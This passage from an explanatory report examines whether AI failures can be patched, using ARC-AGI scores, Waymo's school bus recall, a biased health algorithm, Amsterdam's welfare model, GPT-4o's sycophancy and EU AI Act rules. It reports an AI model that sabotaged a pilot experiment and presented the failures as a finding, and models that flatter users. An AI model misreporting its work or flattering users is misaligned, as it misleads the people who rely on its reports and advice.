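After a failure appears, a developer can search the training data for its source. The simplest tools look for exact matches. Wang and Chen used infini-gram, which can find every occurrence of a phrase in a very large collection of text. Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced an answer by calculating how the answer would have changed if the example had counted for more or less in training. Chen and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers traced failures to particular post-training examples and filtered out those examples.

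An exact match shows only that the model could have learned a phrase from a document. If the phrase occurs in 50,000 documents, the match doesn't show which of them mattered, and a search for "cat" would find nothing in the number lists that trained a student model to favor cats. Influence estimates can find links that don't depend on shared wording, but to confirm them, researchers have to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and check whether the failure disappears. This may take days for post-training data, but testing pretraining data requires training the model from scratch, which outsiders usually can't do because few developers publish that data.

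## Failures that disappeared in later models and failures that stayed

Most outsiders can't afford to retrain a model to test one suspected cause of a failure, but they can plot the error rate against model size or the amount of data to see whether the curve flattens above zero. They can also follow a well-known failure through successive generations of models. Neither method changes one thing at a time, so both provide weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment.

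### Fitting an error floor

Suppose a developer trains the same design on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and measures errors of 30%, 21% and 18%. In the curve used earlier for the triage model, error = α · n^(−β) + δ, each error is the sum of a floor, δ, and an excess that more data can remove. Each tenfold increase in data shrinks the excess by the same factor, so the developer looks for a floor that, when subtracted from the errors, leaves remainders that shrink this way. Subtracting 16.5% leaves 13.5, 4.5 and 1.5 points, each a third of the one before, so the fitted floor is 16.5%. Errors of 30%, 15% and 7.5% would halve each time with nothing subtracted, so the fitted floor would be zero.

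With a million examples, the curve with the floor predicts an error of 17%, and the curve without it predicts 3.75%. A developer who needs to reach 10% should keep collecting data if there is no floor, but should look for a better label, sensor or design if there is one.

Three points are weak evidence, however. The curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through almost any three errors that fall by shrinking amounts, and a perfect fit is no evidence that the formula is right. The fitted floor is also very sensitive to small changes in the measured errors. If the middle error were 23% instead of 21%, the floor would drop from 16.5% to 5.5%. On a test of 500 cases, chance alone shifts a 21% error rate by more than 1.8 points about a third of the time. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) runs into the same problem with a simpler curve,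 calls an uncertainty estimate from three points "essentially degenerate", and uses four instead.

More points help less than one might expect. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) simulated a series of training runs and found two curves that fit within 1% of the best possible. When the curves were extended to 300 times the computing of the largest run, their estimates of the computing needed for a given result differed by a factor of 75. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to separate samples of runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied greatly. They conclude that an estimated floor is unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten, by which time the developer has paid for much of the data.

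How the floor is fitted can even change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through the network. Rescaling after each block appeared to do better at sizes beyond those tested when each version had its own fitted floor, but rescaling before each block stayed ahead when both shared one.

Even a well-measured floor applies only to one design and one kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits a separate floor for each pairing of model and dataset. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) found that the floor on a new task depended on the error inherent in that task, the available data, and how far the task differed from the pretraining task. In the triage example, a better oxygen sensor might lower the floor for group B.

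### The ARC-AGI record

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks made of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. At least two members of the public solved each task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In a May 2025 paper describing the benchmark, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

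ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games with no stated rules or goals. Its score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people playing for the first time. These are the leading results for general-purpose models:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
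| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns help separate the model from the product around it. As The Decoder explains, the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT, one that retains the reasoning and one that condenses long histories. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

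*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.4% for the same model on those games. The paper's software has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Much of the failure was therefore patchable in July, since nobody changed the model's weights in either case. The 95.4% probably overstates how well the patch would work on other games, because anyone can study the public games while designing the software. Zeng and colleagues also replayed games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

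GPT-6 Astra seems to have gained more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from reasoning for longer. In the standard set-up, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

But the standard score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, so the model itself also improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The newsletter Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", which suggests that OpenAI also changed the architecture so that information passes through some layers more than once. Because so much changed at once, outsiders can't tell which changes were necessary for the improvement, or whether fine-tuning GPT-5.6 Sol could have produced it.

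The gains on ARC-AGI-2 also have mixed causes. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks, runs a contest for systems that work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% with a newer open model. In this entry, several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training.

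One experiment did start from the older system. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined the network that won in 2025 with a search program that has no neural network. The combined system scored 31.53%. The comparison with the network's winning score of 24.03% is rough because the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but the patch achieved only a small part of the improvement seen in newer systems.

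### Letter counting and long chains of steps

For years chatbots miscounted the letters in words such as "strawberry". The popular explanation is that a model receives text as tokens and so never sees the separate letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) supports this, arguing that tokens that don't line up with letters cause errors even when a model reasons step by step. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded instead that the main difficulty is the counting itself.

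Measurements inside small models are also evidence against the simple version of the token explanation. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1. Yet probes could read the correct count from the models' internal states more than 80% of the time in most layers, and the last layers then made the correct answer less likely. Models with up to four times as many parameters had the same problem, as did versions trained to follow instructions. Datta and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would fix it.

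Writing out the steps fixes letter-counting errors in at least some models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, counted correctly by spelling out a word whose letters DeepSeek-V3 had miscounted. DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained base model as V3, with the same tokens but different post-training, so R1's success shows that V3's failure could be patched. A product can also avoid the failure by running a one-line program to count the letters.

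Problems with many dependent steps once looked like a deeper limit. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested models on tasks such as long multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on many multiplications made it nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had practised, but it still failed on larger ones, even when trained to write out its working. Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99.9% would raise that figure to 90%.

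Current models can solve problems with many steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Greater accuracy at each step, written reasoning and tools probably all contributed. In one ARC-AGI-3 test that allowed the model to run code, ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra write a program to navigate a maze, then add others to handle combat and predict where guards would move. A correct program can repeat its steps thousands of times without error.

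Developers could therefore patch multiplication failures in 2023 in any product that could call a calculator, even though fine-tuning had failed to teach GPT-3 a general method for multiplying. To patch failures on logic puzzles, they would have needed a model that could correctly turn each puzzle into a program.

### Weaknesses still present in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning experiments and designing charts, and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models it covers met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

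*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the previous round of tests, in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

These weaknesses may not last either. In October the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the grading criteria. In November GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached about 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, a single update cut the share of criteria that Fable missed by about half. A developer could also try patching the weaknesses, for example by instructing a model to propose several designs, run a second pilot and look for faults in the set-up before interpreting a result.

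In July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported "little evidence of AI learning from experience" when models played the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. This finding needs to be retested because it predates GPT-6 Astra.

It is also hard to tell whether sensitivity to rewording has disappeared. The models that Han and colleagues tested on reworded mathematics problems are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026. To find out, researchers would have to give the same reworded problems to successive models from one developer. They would also need to give each model the original wording more than once, because a model sometimes changes its answer by chance.

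Mollick (2026) observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are also harder to track, because judging whether a research idea is stale takes an expert, while anyone can check whether a new model counts letters correctly.

### Selection by fame

Many limits that people once called fundamental disappeared in later models. That is a good reason to doubt the next such claim, but it doesn't show that the older models could be patched. A new generation usually brings new pretraining data, and often a new architecture and different post-training. A customer who still runs an older model needs evidence from that model that a failure can be patched, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores rising without any change to its weights.

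The record of vanished failures is also biased, because developers work hardest on famous failures. Suppose researchers know of 100 failures, ten of them famous, and the next generation of models fixes nine of the famous ones and 18 of the other 90. Someone who follows only the famous ones will conclude that 90% of failures disappear, when the true figure is 27%.

A benchmark score can also improve more than the ability it is meant to measure. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, much as schools teach to an exam. In 2025 some models used the right colours when reasoning about ARC grids, although the prompt gave only numbers and didn't explain which colour each number stood for. Their training data had presumably included ARC puzzles. The withheld games in ARC-AGI-3 make memorising answers harder, but developers can still train models on similar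 games. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but considers the key open question to be how robustly it can model new situations.

Researchers' choices can bias the record the other way. ARC-AGI was built from tasks that were hard for AI systems, so early scores were bound to be low. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from its tests once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Removing solved tasks from a test keeps scores low, however much models improve.

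Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The game has attracted much less attention than ARC-AGI, so this is some evidence that the improvement is broad. A fairer survey would list failures in advance, including obscure ones, and retest all of them on each new model.

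How well known a failure is also affects what its persistence tells us. Developers have trained hard against prompt injection for years, so the fact that it still works on their newest models suggests that the cause may lie in the design. An obscure failure may persist through three generations only because nobody has tried to fix it.

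## What happened when deployed systems were repaired

When a supplier says it has fixed a product that a city or hospital is using, records of earlier repairs are more relevant than retests of new models on old failures, because they show whether a fault came back in ordinary use. Few such records are public. The fullest one from the past two years concerns Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

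### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and other traffic generally has to wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. After the incident reached the news, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry. NHTSA's opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2025), described earlier incidents of the same kind as likely, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

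Waymo gave its explanation that December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved it on. According to Waymo, the older feature had not caused this before the predictions changed.

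Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in cars passing buses. Their fix made the cars prioritize waiting for a bus with active signals over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, along with other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, but no collisions.

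But Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, mentions 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by then. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's count at 24 by mid-January. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and the district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another violation on 25 March, while children were boarding.

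On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was good enough, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents. "A majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to its filing, RQ26006, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

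Neither statement shows whether the update worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and about 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. Suppose NHTSA had counted 50 incidents, 20 in the first period and 30 in the second. Most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. The actual incidents after the update do show that it did not end the problem.

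Waymo's reply is weak evidence for different reasons. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a citation. Schools were also closed for much of the summer.

### Sorting the later incidents by cause

A later incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall filing. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

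The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the investigators did, because the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. A person's wrong answer to the software's query explains why the car moved, but not why the software needed human input about a bus with its signals on, or why one mistaken reply was enough to override those signals.

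As far as the preliminary report shows, the November software update did not contribute to this failure. The car waited, as the update required, until a remote worker told it that the signals were off. A parent in Austin could still reasonably blame Waymo, since the remote worker is part of the service and the car passed the bus.

An investigator has to sort each recurrence in this way before deciding what it says about a patch:

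| Cause of a later incident | Verdict on the November update | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The car had not yet received the update | None | Finish installing it |
| The software again put clearing the way first | The update failed | Change the priorities again, or redesign how the software sets them |
| The software did not recognise the bus's signals | The update did not cover this fault | More training examples or better sensors |
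| A remote worker gave a wrong answer | The update did not cover this fault | A second check, or no power to override the signals |

Some of Austin's early complaints may belong in the first row. Waymo reported in a letter of 5 November that its software updates were in place, and the district wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred since that letter. But the last cars did not receive the update until 17 November. The third row may also apply. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* includes a statement from Waymo that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns, which would make sense if the software had trouble reading some of them.

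Waymo holds most of the information needed to fill in the table. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked the company for the software version in use at each incident, the time of any request for remote help, video, and Waymo's account of the cause. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

The request covered incidents from the previous three years, so the answers could test both Waymo's explanation and its repair. If cars were already passing buses for the same reason in 2024, the August release can't be the whole cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asks why Waymo had not dealt with the behaviour earlier if it was old, and how it got through the company's checks if it was new.

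Sorting failures by cause can also hide a design flaw, because a company could assign every recurrence to a new, narrow cause and declare each patch a success while its cars still pass school buses. If several patches each remove their own cause but new causes keep appearing, the failures probably share a deeper weakness in the design. Koopman suggests that learning to drive end to end from data could be one such weakness, because he would expect a system trained that way to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign attached to a bus. He doesn't claim that this caused the Austin incidents, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether it did.

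### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Austin's school district had asked for a restriction rather than another patch. It wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, but in 2026 it restricted its own cars after two other faults.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. That day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to limit driving when and where fast roads had a higher risk of flooding. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the restriction covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

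Such a restriction works immediately and requires knowing only where the fault appears. It doesn't change the software, so a month without a flooded car suggests that the restriction is working but provides almost no evidence about whether the cars have become better at stopping for water.

Waymo's cars drove into roadworks again after the company lifted a restriction on freeway driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify the root causes. It began installing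 new software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

The April measures dealt with known closures. Waymo attributes the May events to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, so those events don't prove that the April measures failed at their purpose. They do show that the first return to service came before Waymo understood how else its cars could enter a construction zone.

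In both the school bus fault and part of the Bay Area fault, the software ranked a lesser concern above a more important one. Waymo repaired each by changing the ranking for that situation. Two short company filings are not enough evidence to establish that the faults share a cause, but a third fault of the same kind would be a good reason to examine how the software sets priorities in general.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

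Like the hypothetical triage model, a commercial algorithm used in US hospitals learned the wrong target. Hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined its scores for about 50,000 patients at one large hospital. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

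The algorithm's target was the cost of a patient's care over the next year, which it predicted well for both Black and white patients without using race as an input. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm scored them as needing less help. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

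To test this diagnosis, the researchers trained new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target must therefore have caused the difference.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

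This was a redesign by the definition used here, although it needed no new sensors, patients or architecture. A built-in failure can therefore be fairly easy to remove once someone has found the decision that caused it.

The 84% comes from recalculating scores on stored records. It doesn't measure how many more Black patients entered a programme, which also depends on doctors, the number of places and whether hospitals adopted the new version. The new target depends on diagnoses, so patients with poor access to doctors may still look healthier than they are.

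### A label that Google Photos stopped using

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the product from using the label at all.

The block stayed in place through several generations of image recognition. Simonite (2018), in *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, tested the app with tens of thousands of animal pictures. The app found many species, but searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Grant and Hill (2023), in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*, ran a smaller test five years later and got much the same result. Google told them that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm.

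The block has prevented one insult, but it is a narrow repair because it acts on a word after the model has classified the picture. Two former employees told Grant and Hill that Google had put too few photographs of Black people in the training data. If so, the same gap could have caused other mistakes that blocking a label would not fix.

Simonite found that a separate Google service for businesses could still identify gorillas, so the record doesn't show that Google never learned to tell the pictures apart. Google more likely removed the search term because it would otherwise have had to show an extremely low error rate. If the app labelled a billion pictures of people a day, an error rate of one in 100 million would still produce about ten such insults daily. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, Google would need to test about 300 million representative pictures with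 no mistakes. Removing the search term inconveniences users very little by comparison.

The case fits the definition of a built-in failure only because the required standard is so strict. Ordinary retraining may well have made the error rare enough to be acceptable if the model were confusing two breeds of dog. Outsiders can't check, because the block hides what the current model would output without it.

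### Amsterdam's reweighted fraud model

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city tried to find bias in Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation, before the model affected anyone. The city left out nationality, gender and age as inputs, consulted outside experts, and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

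Tests before launch found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western background more often than others. The city blamed the training data, so it gave less weight to cases in which investigators had found a problem with a non-Western applicant and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. Strictly, this was retraining rather than a patch, but retraining so small a model took few resources. In the city's tests, the difference almost disappeared.

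In 2023 Amsterdam ran the repaired model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model showed a different bias, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also failed to reduce the number of investigations, which had been one of the reasons for building it, and the city ended the project.

One possible cause is that the training records covered only people already selected for investigation, while the pilot covered new applicants in general. Weights that balance errors in the first population may not balance them in the second. Changing the weights to correct one comparison, as the city did, can also shift errors between other groups. Even with perfect data, the city would have had to choose between kinds of fairness if the groups differed in how often their applications contained problems, as the fairness identity shows.

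Chance may have contributed too. If the true rate of wrongful flags were 25% in both of two groups of 800 applicants, about one pilot in 15 would still show a gap of 4 percentage points or more between them. A longer pilot could have distinguished a stable bias from a temporary one, but it would have exposed more people to a system that the city already had reason to distrust.

In Smart Check, one repair on one dataset held up in testing and failed in the pilot. That is too little evidence to conclude, as some people do, that no welfare model can be fair. The pilot still succeeded as a test, because the city measured the repaired model on new people before relying on it, and acted on the result.

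### The flattery that remained after a rollback

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 removed the sudden increase in flattery but could not remove any flattery the earlier version had.

The process that let the update through also needed repair. OpenAI reported that its standard tests looked good and that users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no specific test for flattery, and it released the update. It later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

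Later measurements suggest that further training helped. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.145 for GPT-4o on a test of flattery, where lower is better, and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model that replaced it that August. In a sample of real conversations, OpenAI found that flattering replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are the company's own early measurements. They show that the newer model flatters less, but they don't establish that training against flattery was the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways.

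Sycophancy is not limited to one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

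That preference is a reason to expect the problem to recur. Any developer who trains on user approval risks rewarding flattery again, and a rollback doesn't remove the commercial pressure to do so. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained about losing a warmer companion, and OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to the old model again. The April fault could be patched, but it came partly from training on user approval, which developers have good business reasons to keep doing.

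### Which repairs reach the public record

Of these cases, only the health algorithm has a comparison group, because researchers could rescore the same patients with a different target. Nobody knows how often Waymo's cars would have passed school buses in 2026 without the November update. Driving conditions were changing and the update made several changes at once, so even a clear fall in incidents would not show what had caused it.

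Waymo may briefly have had a better comparison, because it installed the update gradually from 5 to 17 November and cars with the old and new software were on the road on the same days. Comparing how often each group passed stopped buses would have come close to a controlled experiment. Citations were too rare for this, at fewer than two a week across the fleet, but Waymo's own monitoring also catches events that lead to no citation. The recall filing mentions a successful validation of the fix but gives no results.

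Without Waymo's data, outsiders can disagree widely about how safe its cars are around school buses. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, expresses confidence that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers, but human drivers also vastly outnumber Waymo's cars. A fair comparison needs the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus in Austin. Peña has given only a national figure, telling a local station that Waymo's cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026).

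How visible a fault is depends on who happens to be watching. Austin put cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024, for reasons unrelated to Waymo. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a violation as it happened. A city without cameras could have had just as many violations but far fewer citations, and a company that looked only at citations there might have believed its repair had worked.

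Successful repairs are even harder to find. A fault that engineers notice and fix before anyone complains seldom leads to a recall, a news report or an inquiry. NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo's school bus behaviour because of a news report. Public cases therefore probably overstate how often repairs fail for faults that companies notice. They also leave out failed repairs that nobody outside the company has detected, so the published record isn't enough to estimate even a rough success rate for patches in general.

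## What regulators can demand before they accept a fix

NHTSA can order Waymo to hand over the records that would show whether its school bus update worked, but a parent in Austin can't. The law that covers a product determines what an authority can find out about a repair and what it can do if the repair fails. None of the laws described here explicitly distinguishes patchable failures from built-in ones, though several come close.

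### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit and welfare, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider (usually the developer) must report it to the authorities within 15 days. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* gives shorter limits of 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

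The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. During its investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Overwriting the faulty version with a patch could destroy the only copy in which anyone can reproduce the failure. Authorities can also order their own measures within seven days of a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

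Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention model weights. Checking the data and documentation before the code makes sense for a system like Amsterdam's welfare model, because its code would not have shown that the training records covered only people the city had already selected for investigation.

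Authorities can't yet use most of this. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to report incidents formally began on 2 August 2026, the date in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. But the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty will probably apply to few systems before December 2027.

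One reason for the delay is a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Until the others are published, a provider and an authority may disagree about whether a repair is good enough, with no agreed test to settle it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only provided more time.

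The Omnibus also keeps an exemption that could affect which repairs companies choose. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from re-certifying old products, but it also gives the owner of a faulty one a reason to keep patching it. Replacing a bad target would probably count as a significant change and bring in the full requirements, while adding a filter probably would not. A long round of fine-tuning is harder to classify.

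### A ban that depends on safeguards

One new EU rule does mention where a failure comes from. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

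A general image model may well have the ability because it learned from pictures of both faces and bodies, which would be a built-in cause by the definition used here. Even so, the provider may keep the ability and rely on patches. The possible safeguards listed in the regulation include cleaning the data, refusal training, filters and limits on use. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. The provider must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

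A provider would struggle to defend its safeguards if its model refused plain requests but complied when someone used a well-known trick. Passing tests against a fixed list of attacks wouldn't help much either, because attackers adapt.

### What the EU can demand from developers of general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can start by requesting information, and providers face fines for incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The EU AI Act allows the office to evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model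 through an interface or other technical means, including source code. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, draft procedural rules would also let the Commission inspect weights and hosting infrastructure.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), the Commission can request measures to reduce such a risk after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

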